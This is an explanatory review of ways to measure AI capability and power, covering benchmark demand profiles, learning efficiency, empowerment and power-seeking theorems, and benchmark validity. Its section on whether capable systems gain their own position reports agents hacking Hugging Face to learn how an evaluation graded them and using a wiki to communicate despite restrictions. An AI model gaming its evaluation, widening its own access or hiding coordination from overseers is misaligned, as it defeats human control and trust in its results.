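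An agent's measured capability also depends on how long the test runs. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn and another that explores for 80 turns at 0.2 before earning 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns the first has 90 points and the second 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by about 936 to 900. In their formula, each environment sets how much early and late rewards count. A real test has to stop at some point, and MC-AIXI's results show that the stopping point can change which agent scores highest.

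The tester must also decide what the system may know beforehand. A child learns quickly but can do much less than an experienced adult. Legg and Hutter favour measuring the speed of learning. Legg and Veness note that a very powerful agent would do well on any reference machine if it could first practise on sample environments, so allowing practice changes what the score means. A language model trained on much of the internet has, in effect, already practised almost any familiar task.

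The definition ignores the amount of computation a system uses, but every test has to limit it. A developer who wants to know the most a system could do will set the limit high, while a company deciding whether to use the system will set it near what it is willing to pay.

The largest choice is which environments to include and how much each should count. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of energy efficiency, makes it openly by replacing the infinite sum with a finite list of $n$ tasks:

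$$I(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iP_i(\pi),$$

where $P_i(\pi)$ is the system's performance on task $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is a weight for the task's difficulty. Anyone can calculate this, and anyone can dispute the list and the weights. If the weights are all equal to $1/n$, it is an ordinary benchmark average.

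## Capability as a profile of abilities

An evaluator can avoid the argument over how to weight tasks by not adding their scores together. A hospital that wants a system to read case notes and calculate doses has little use for a total that also counts knowledge of history. It would rather know how well the system reads and calculates, and how much medical knowledge it has. On this view, capability is a profile of abilities, each with its own level.

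*AI Evaluation* (2014) describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, so an evaluator has to infer ability levels from task results.

### Raising the demands until the system fails

Voudouris and colleagues treat capability as a disposition, like fragility, and propose measuring it the same way. To find out how fragile a type of glass is, an engineer strikes it with increasing force and records the force at which it breaks.

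For arithmetic, the counterpart of force might be the number of steps in a problem, the number of digits or the amount of carrying. The evaluator can plot the success rate against one of these and summarise the curve with a single number, such as the largest number of steps at which the system still nearly always succeeds.

An average score can hide large differences between systems. Suppose a test has ten problems that take from one to ten steps. System A solves the six shortest, while system B solves six scattered across the whole range, so both score 60%. A user with a three-step problem can rely on A, but can't tell from B's results whether B would solve it. Those results suggest that something other than length makes problems hard for B, and the evaluator should look for it.

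The evaluator has to define the demands before running the system. Otherwise, difficulty would depend on which systems fail, as it does in the Rasch model. Defining the demands first also lets the evaluator write new problems at a chosen level and compare two systems that never took the same test. The evaluator can do this without knowing how the system works inside, just as an engineer can measure breaking force without a theory of molecular bonds.

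Voudouris and colleagues hope to use such curves to estimate abilities that nobody can safely test. Just as engineers estimate the strength of a structure without destroying it, an evaluator might vary the demands of harmless tasks and extrapolate to dangerous ones. This works only if both kinds of task share the demands that matter. Voudouris and colleagues concede that there is no mature theory of what makes a problem hard for a language model, so the extrapolation is not yet an established method.

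Harding and Sharadin analyze the word "can". On their account, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This describes a general ability, so "Jian can hit a home run" may be true even if Jian misses the next pitch. To test such a claim, an evaluator needs a way to create opportunities to show the ability and a rule for what counts as success. In one of their examples, Kevin judges Ming vases. If he were tested only on Yuan vases, his verdicts would be evidence of how well he judges Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike.

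The right occasions for testing a model also depend on its intended use. If a model will mostly judge whether reviews of romantic comedies are favourable, a good test contains many such reviews, but that test might suit another purpose badly. Harding and Sharadin also allow the rule for success to cover more than output, for example by requiring the model to represent a particular property of the input internally.

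Their analysis gives a yes or no for each ability, whereas Voudouris and colleagues want a curve. An evaluator can combine the two by asking the yes-or-no question at every level of difficulty, for example whether the model can reliably add two-digit numbers, then three-digit numbers, and so on.

### How ADeLe builds a profile

The most developed attempt to do this for language models is ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, began with a list of 18 demands that a question can make:

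- Eleven are cognitive. They include attention, verbal comprehension, logical and quantitative reasoning, learning new concepts, modelling other people's minds and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge.
- Five are kinds of knowledge, covering the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and everyday life.
- Two are called extraneous. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question, or one like it, has appeared before. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to read and complete it.

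The researchers also record how hard the answer is to guess, since someone who knows nothing has a one-in-four chance of correctly answering a multiple-choice question with four options.

Each demand has a rubric, a written guide to levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three example questions for each level. In a well-known psychological puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must work out where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. To make levels comparable across demands, the researchers used a rule of thumb that about one person in $10^{l-1}$ could answer a question at level $l$, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

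Next, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five people rated a sample of 900 and then discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. All five had co-written the paper and knew the rubrics well, so people outside the project might agree with GPT-4o less.

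The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each ability, they plotted each model's success rate at each level of demand and fitted an S-shaped curve. Few questions demand only one ability, so for each level of, say, natural science, they used the questions that demanded no other ability at a higher level. A model's ability is roughly the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

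For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, the natural-science curve gave an ability of 4.3. The model answered 62% of the questions behind that curve correctly. If someone copied the level-5 questions 500 times, the model's average would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. The researchers had no questions at the far end of the curve, so they assumed that every model would fail at level 20 and gave this imaginary point half of the total weight in the fit.

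In the profiles, larger models scored higher on knowledge. Models trained to reason at length before answering scored higher on logic and mathematics. They also did better at modelling other minds, although only about 300 questions tested that ability.

The ratings can also show which abilities a benchmark demands. In a 2026 article recommending the method, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were claimed to measure with those they did measure. It scored each benchmark's validity as the share of all the abilities on either list that appeared on both. The science benchmark SciBench scored highest, at 40%, and nine of the 14 scored zero. This measure is harsh, because a reasoning test scores lower if it also measures knowledge, but the results support the complaint that benchmark names are unreliable.

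### One question set against one profile

One question that Zhou and colleagues rated is a medical problem about a 58-year-old man. Its five highest demands include applied science (which covers medicine) at level 5 and natural science at level 4. The table compares some of the question's demands with the abilities of an imaginary model.

| Ability | Demand of the question, $d$ | Ability of the model, $a$ | $\sigma(a-d)$ |
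|---|---|---|---|
| Applied sciences | 5 | 3.5 | 0.18 |
| Natural sciences | 4 | 4.3 | 0.57 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.0 | 0.73 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4.0 | 0.88 |

The last column turns each gap into a probability with the same S-shaped function as the Rasch model, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The model reads and reasons well enough, but its knowledge of medicine is a level and a half too low. A simple comparison therefore predicts that the model will fail because it lacks medical knowledge, and suggests supplying that knowledge as a remedy.

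To get a single prediction, the researchers tried combining the probabilities with a generalised mean:

$$S=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^r\right)^{1/r}.$$

When $r=1$, this is the ordinary average, and as $r$ falls, the lowest probabilities count for more. Of the three values they tried, 0.25 generally worked best at separating successes from failures. Applied to the five rows above, it gives 0.58, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary average. (The full formula includes all 18 demands and the chance of guessing correctly.)

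So the formula gives the model a slightly better than even chance of success, although it probably lacks the medical knowledge it needs, because the four good scores compensate for the bad one. Sometimes this is reasonable, since a person who can't make out a face may recognise the voice. But reading fluently doesn't supply a medical fact that the question leaves out. A list of abilities therefore needs a rule for combining them, and the right rule may differ from task to task.

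### How well the demand levels predict success

Zhou and colleagues made their main predictions with a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, rather than with this formula. They trained it to predict from a question's demand levels whether a given model would answer correctly. They compared it with two methods that used the question's text instead. One was a smaller Llama model fine-tuned for the task, and the other was a random forest that used averages of numerical representations of the words.

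Each predictor is scored by its AUROC, the chance that it gave a higher probability of success to a random question the model answered correctly than to a random one the model got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Trained Llama | Word representations |
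|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

Predictions from the demand levels were no better than the trained Llama's on familiar tasks, but they were better on unfamiliar material, where an evaluator most needs them. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predicted probabilities of success differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained Llama. Fitting the demand levels took 4 seconds on an ordinary processor, while training the Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

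Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, reports about 88% prediction accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The corresponding figures in the 2025 preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87, which don't measure the share of correct predictions. Those AUROCs are for familiar tasks. On unfamiliar benchmarks, they fell to 0.83 and 0.82 for these two models, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model.

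These results support the demand levels more than they support the ability profiles, because the random forest doesn't use profiles. The formula that uses them had an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o on the full set of questions, compared with 0.88 for the random forest on familiar tasks. Its probabilities were off by about 13 percentage points, compared with about 1 for the random forest. A profile is easier to understand than a random forest, but predictions based on profiles are currently less accurate.

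Some of the predictive power also has little to do with cognitive ability. A random forest given only atypicality, volume and the difficulty of guessing scored 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on unfamiliar benchmarks. A forest given every input except those three scored 0.827 and 0.731, so the cognitive and knowledge demands add a good deal.

The published scales are also limited at the high end, because the best of the 15 models often succeeded even at level 5 and the collection has few harder questions. Much stronger models have appeared since. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10, and the ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help write new versions.

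### Ten abilities and nine scales

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with a profile of ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and an AI that scores 100% would count as AGI.

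GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, such as remembering a user's corrections and applying them later. This contrast is more informative than the total score. Because the definition specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, testers can replace questions that have leaked into training data, but they also have more room to disagree about a score.

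Adding up the ten marks raises the problem of weights again. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a severe deficiency in one ability usually impairs a person's overall functioning, whereas an average lets strong abilities hide the deficiency. If we instead multiplied the ten marks and took the tenth root, GPT-5's zero for storing memories would reduce its overall score to zero. This seems too severe for a system that millions of people found useful, but it shows how much the score depends on the rule for combining abilities.

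The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They cover nine areas, including language, social interaction, creativity and the manipulation of objects, each with a five-level scale. They also cover robots, which ADeLe and the ten-ability definition leave out. Experts judge where AI systems fall on each scale. The ADeLe Team considers this less robust than calculating profiles from test results, but concedes that it is simpler and useful to policymakers.

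### Chollet's alternative: efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet rejects skill as the measure of intelligence, whether it is reported as one score or as a profile. He argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a given task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. A chess program may beat every human player because its developers gave it enough chess knowledge or training data. Its skill reflects their work, and it may be no better at learning anything else.

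Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. Leaving out the weights and averages in his full formula, the main part for one task is

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}.$$

Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is what it took in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what that experience prepared it for. If two systems start with the same knowledge, learn a game equally well and face equally unfamiliar positions in the test, the one that needed fewer practice games scores higher. A system that had already practised every position in the test would score zero, because the test would not require it to generalise.

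His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object, so knowing many facts gives little advantage. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games.

ADeLe treats learning as one ability among many, and uses atypicality to account for questions a model may have memorised. Chollet would regard the rest of the profile as a record of what a system has already learned. Two systems with identical profiles could perform very differently on a task that is new to both.

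However, a buyer usually wants to know how well a system does a particular task, which his definition doesn't measure. A company that needs tax returns completed has no reason to prefer a quick learner to a system that already does them well. Similarly, a government worried about cyberattacks needs to know what a system can do, since an attack does the same damage however much training data the system needed. Skill determines what a system can do now, and learning efficiency matters more as its situation becomes less familiar. Power to reach goals in many environments seems to require both.

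Chollet's quantities are also hard to measure. He defines them with the same mathematics of shortest programs that makes universal intelligence impossible to calculate exactly. Applying his formula to a commercial model would require knowing its training data, which developers seldom publish in full. Researchers could still test whether a profile should include learning efficiency by taking systems with nearly equal profiles, measuring how many examples each needs to learn a new skill, and checking whether those that need fewer do better on later, unfamiliar tasks.

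### A list borrowed from human psychology

According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory but dropped six sensory or physical domains. Psychologists developed the theory by analysing how people's scores on many tests vary together. But machines' abilities may not group together as people's do. Nearly anyone who can solve hard equations can also do simple sums, but language models have sometimes solved the equations and failed at the sums.

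Defenders of the ten-ability definition can reply that humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence, and that the definition is meant to describe human-level AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that, because psychologists fixed the structure beforehand, nobody can narrow the list to suit a favoured system after seeing the results.

Zhou and colleagues accept part of the objection. They consider working memory and processing speed uninformative about AI, although Hendrycks and colleagues give the two a fifth of the total score. Their own list draws on studies of animals and AI research as well as human psychology. It still relies on a human standard, because its levels refer to how many people could answer a question. For most of the abilities, the models' success rates fell clearly as the level rose, which suggests that difficulty for people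 has some bearing on difficulty for models. Without that link, the human standard would be a serious fault. The link was weakest for knowledge of social science, where success rates changed relatively little across levels.

One alternative is to derive the abilities from the data through factor analysis, which identifies groups of scores that rise and fall together. The ADeLe Team points out that studies of language models have found different numbers of factors, partly because the models keep changing.

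The better defence of a list of abilities is that it predicts success well, whatever its origin. ADeLe's list does, but other lists might predict equally well. A random forest using only six of ADeLe's measures had an AUROC of 0.742 on unfamiliar benchmarks, almost the same as the 0.747 for all 19. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as researchers then test which ones predict success. Predictive success is a good reason to use such a list, but it is weak evidence that a model really has 18 separate abilities.

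### What joins the abilities in action

Even a correct list of abilities could leave out whatever makes them work together. Someone may know the rules of the road, see well and steer accurately, and still drive badly because they can't do it all at once. Language models might also have skills that fail when combined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the ten-ability definition excludes autonomous agency, and that covering many domains is different from coping with new conditions. The definition includes planning, but only as part of on-the-spot reasoning.

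ADeLe partly addresses this, because nearly all of its questions make several demands at once. To answer the medical question, a model would have to combine reading, reasoning and medical knowledge. The random forest can also learn that two demands are harder together than apart, unlike a simple logistic regression, which just adds up the effects of the demands. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the random forest scored 0.747 and the regression scored 0.710. We would expect this gap if combinations matter, though some of it may come from curved relationships between single demands and success.

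However, all of these combinations occur within a single answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their collection contains few questions requiring interaction or decisions that adapt to events. They also treat volume as extraneous. In their example, ten easy sums marked as one exercise are harder than one sum, because a single slip spoils the result, but need no more quantitative ability. This is sensible for measuring arithmetic but less so for measuring the power to reach goals, since running a project consists largely of getting many fairly easy things right in succession and noticing the ones that went wrong.

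The dispositional view can account for this by adding demands such as the number of dependent steps or the chance to recover from an error. An experiment could settle whether it needs to. Researchers could build profiles from systems' answers to single questions and use them to predict which long, interactive tasks each system will complete. If these predictions were nearly as accurate as those of a method trained on such tasks, the existing abilities would be enough. If they were much less accurate, even after accounting for task length, the profile would need another ability for coordinating the others.

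## Power that comes from position, tools and access

What a system can bring about depends partly on where it is placed, so even a complete profile of its abilities wouldn't determine it. A program that writes well can't send an email without an internet connection, but with a company's passwords and bank account it could ruin the company. Some researchers conclude that power comes largely from tools, money and authority, and that tests of a model alone miss much of it.

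### Power before intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should study power rather than intelligence if we want to know how AI will affect the world. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". Their evidence is that people today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate. They credit this to knowledge and tools, including the scientific and social knowledge behind large organisations such as governments.

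The comparison shows that tools can make an enormous difference. It can't show that intelligence matters little, because it holds intelligence roughly constant. Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) about data on the market value of human IQ, which cover only differences among people. He asks how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry about AI as a causal chain in which more capability may lead to more power, and more power may lead to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that power will follow, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, partly by applying the security principle of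 least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires. They also expect people to gain power from AI, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They acknowledge chess as an exception, since a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

If power depends on the setting, a test that leaves out the setting can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer and would not be available when the tool was needed. They similarly criticize *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which measured persuasion partly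 by whether people would give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so success reveals little about whether a model could talk someone into a dangerous act. For useful applications, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building the product and trying it with professionals in realistic conditions.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since refined their position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI couldn't remove them by improving its own design. They call capability thresholds "necessary but not always sufficient conditions for impact". Failing a fair test could therefore show that a system lacks an ability it would need, but passing would not establish that it has power. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement,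 in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the framework more conditionally, "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through such self-improvement.

### Hanson's objection about wealth

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* measures an agent's optimisation power by how improbable its success would otherwise have been. In a 2008 comment on it, the economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, so it wasn't clear what set intelligence apart.

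Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with bits of optimisation in an arbitrary domain. His follow-up post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Hanson answered that simple division made little sense. He preferred what economists call a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features:

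$$y=f(\theta,r).$$

Here $y$ is the output, $\theta$ is the properties of the system and $r$ is its resources. An economist can then ask how much output rises when one input increases and the others stay the same.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky agreed that simply dividing bits by operations was naive. One mind might achieve 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another mind might achieve 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve the same number of bits per operation, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed. If each try takes one operation, a random search of a trillion tries will typically find something about as rare as one in a trillion, which is 40 bits. Doubling the tries adds only one bit, so reaching 80 bits with two trillion operations takes a far better method.

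He was left with an ordering instead of a number, in which one agent ranks as more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. Some pairs can't be ranked, such as two programs where one does better when both get an hour of computing and the other does better when both get a week.

Yudkowsky also doubted that economists could measure the inputs. The memories that go into an essay do not come in interchangeable units, as computing time does. Almost anything has a market price, but only because buyers have already used their own intelligence to judge what it is worth.

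Hanson's objection succeeds against optimisation power on its own, since Yudkowsky had to bring in resources to answer it. Controlling for resources answers the objection only where everyone agrees on what counts as a resource. Computing time clearly counts, but a file of solutions that an AI agent saved from earlier tasks could count as either a resource or part of the agent.

### Measuring the power that a situation offers

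Other researchers measure what a situation would allow an agent to do. One such measure is empowerment, which *Empowerment* (2013) defines as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later detect. For a situation $s$, in a simple version that uses the later state of the world instead of sensor readings,

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s).$$

$A$ is the agent's action, $S'$ is the state that follows, and $I$ is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a)$ over actions. An agent whose actions change nothing has zero empowerment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that an agent that can reliably choose among $N$ distinguishable outcomes has $\log_2 N$ bits of empowerment.

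Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, begin from goals. They describe power as "the ability to achieve goals in general" and define a quantity written in capitals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(V^{*}_{\text{avg}}(s,\gamma)-\mathbb{E}[X]\right).$$

$V^{*}_{\text{avg}}$ is the total reward a perfect planner would collect from situation $s$, averaged over randomly drawn goals. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts $\mathbb{E}[X]$, the average reward of a single state, because the agent does not control where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

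Suppose a traveller stands at a railway station and will stay for good in whichever town she goes to. A goal gives each town a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If her goal makes three towns worth 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, she gets 0.9 when all the lines are open, but only 0.5 if the line to the second town is closed. To average over all goals, note that the chance that all $n$ rewards fall below $x$ is $x^n$. The expected value of the best one is therefore

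$$\int_0^1(1-x^n)\,dx=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

| Towns she can reach | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 3/4 |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 0.99 |

The traveller has the same skill in every row but a different number of towns to choose from. With one town she has no choice, and POWER falls to its minimum, the average reward. Each extra town adds less to POWER than the one before, because the best of a hundred towns is already close to perfect.

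Waiting reduces POWER. If the traveller must wait one step before choosing among three towns, her POWER is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\gamma$. This is more than the 2/3 from an immediate choice between two towns only when $\gamma$ is above 2/3, so a traveller who cares little about the future has more POWER at the smaller station.

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence scores a particular agent by averaging over environments. Turner and colleagues' POWER is almost the reverse, because it scores a particular situation by averaging over goals and assumes a perfect planner. Empowerment also assumes the best use of the available actions, so neither POWER nor empowerment measures how well a real agent would use its position.

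Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, work with a measure that does depend on the agent's behaviour. For each goal $g$ it takes $C(s,g)$, the probability that the agent would attain the goal if it pursued it, and combines these as

$$\log_2\sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta\ge 1.$$

A larger $\zeta$ gives more weight to goals that the agent attains reliably. Suppose $\zeta=1$ and the traveller's goals are to reach each of the three towns. If she always catches the right train, she scores $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. If she misreads the timetable and ends up in the wrong town half the time, she scores $\log_2 1.5$, or 0.58 bits, although her empowerment and POWER haven't changed.

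Empowerment also does not measure whether the options are useful. A screen with 1,024 background colours offers 10 bits of control, far more than the choice among three towns. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can choose an interface with many useless options over one that lets the person reach every goal. They also compared empowerment and goal attainment with goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. In simulated random environments the three scores were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time.

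An agent can have more or fewer options than it believes. *Active Inference* (2026) calls real control objective empowerment and believed control subjective empowerment. If one of the traveller's three lines has closed without her knowledge, she has 1 bit of objective empowerment and 1.58 bits of subjective empowerment. A model that doesn't know it can use a tool has more control than it believes, so a test may understate what it could do after one line of instruction.

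### Whether capable systems gain their own position

A capable agent can add to the options it is given. It might earn money, persuade someone to lend it a password, or write a tool it lacks. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on which abilities could make AI dangerous, gives the example of a system that can't handle a Rubik's Cube but can pay or persuade a person to solve it. On this argument, an agent's position depends partly on its capability, and a test that fixes the tools in advance does not measure the ability to get better ones.

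Turner and colleagues give the argument a mathematical basis. Suppose one branch of a junction leads to a single town and the other leads to two. If the rewards of all three towns are drawn in the same way, the best town lies on the two-town branch two thirds of the time. A patient, perfect planner with a random goal will therefore usually take the branch with more options. Turner and colleagues prove more general versions of this result under certain conditions, but it can fail for impatient agents. In one counterexample with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.12$, about 91% of randomly drawn goals favour the path with less POWER.

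Real systems aren't perfect planners, and a theorem about which choice is best doesn't establish that a real system can carry it out. Events in 2026 are more direct evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions. These agents widened their own access, so a system's access can exceed what its operator grants. A supporter of least privilege can answer that the restrictions were badly built and that better ones would have held.

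Critics also question whether slow change implies human control. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

Researchers could investigate this dispute by placing several systems in a realistic simulated economy, giving each the same small budget and an email account, and letting people defend their own money and passwords. If systems with better test scores consistently ended up with more money and access, position would be largely an effect of capability. If the results depended mostly on the starting budget and the quality of the defences, they would support Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

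### Capabilities that confer strategic power

A middle view between measuring every ability and measuring only access is to look for the particular abilities that lead to power. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen. They include predicting how individuals and groups will behave, persuading people, building coalitions, and acquiring resources under plans that last for years.

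A system could have these skills without being generally intelligent, or do well on most tests and still lack them. The essay describes a system that rapidly improves itself through AI research but learns about people almost entirely without interacting with them. Such a system might never become an exceptional strategist, though the essay calls this implausible.

A commenter objected that a cunning agent on a laptop, with little money, couldn't do much. The essay's author replied that the definition already covers this case because it concerns action as well as reasoning, so a brilliant strategist sealed inside a simulation has no strategic power. This answers the objection, but it also makes an agent's position part of the definition again, so a test of strategic reasoning alone can't determine whether a system has crossed the threshold.

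Another reader pointed out that the threshold also moves because people equipped with AI become better strategists, so AI systems might never overtake them. The author agreed that this was possible but thought AI agents could adopt many of the same aids, with exceptions such as brain-computer implants. The essay concedes that its milestone is still vague.

### What an evaluator should hold fixed

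In Hanson's terms, a fair comparison of two models keeps $r$ the same and changes $\theta$, so both models need the same scaffold, budget, permissions and time. The ranking may change with the budget, so the comparison is worth repeating at several budget levels.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that evaluators should make the opposite comparison, keeping the model the same and changing what it can access. For example, they could let the model first read a company's email, then send email, then make payments. The change in results at each step shows how much that permission adds.

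If position is partly an effect of capability, the evaluator should fix only the starting resources, the time allowed and the rules of the environment, and count anything the system acquires along the way as part of the result. A test that gives every system the same tools throughout, and blocks any attempt to get others, would not measure a system's ability to improve its position.

Measured strategic capability also depends on the opposition. A system may negotiate very well against untrained volunteers but fail against professionals. The evaluator has to specify who the human rivals are, how much money they have and which AI tools they may use. If the system has a larger budget than its rivals, it may win only because of the extra money.

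## Whether benchmarks measure distinct abilities or one general ability

Developers name benchmarks after abilities such as "reasoning", "knowledge" and "coding". A profile of a model's abilities is accurate only if each benchmark measures the ability it is named after. A single benchmark can fail to do this because it is badly made, but the whole set can also fail if the benchmarks all rank models by the same general quality.

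### How designers define and check their benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check on individual benchmarks. The researchers began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and cut these to 2,189 with a keyword search. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen out most of the irrelevant ones. Then 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what it was supposed to measure, how its designers chose and scored the tasks, and what the designers claimed about the results.

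About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. About 53% offered evidence of construct validity, though the standard was generous, since an argument that the design captured what users wanted could count. Only 35% compared the benchmark with similar ones, the minimum for checking convergent validity. When comparing models, 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

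The choice of questions was also a problem, because about 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever material was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model calculates with large numbers.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define what they are measuring, keep other skills out of the score, sample the questions representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused material, prepare for leaked answers, use proper statistics, study the errors, and explain why the test is valid. They apply these recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its creators attribute the difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and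 colleagues suggest measuring how much each contributes. They still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they object to treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

When two reviewers coded the same articles for the review, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the review draws on conference articles, it also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish themselves, some of which have been very influential.

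### Faulty tests, leaked answers and saturation

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a set of 500 real problems from public Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and it passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. Although three software engineers had checked each problem, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

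OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. Other tests checked for features that the description did not request.

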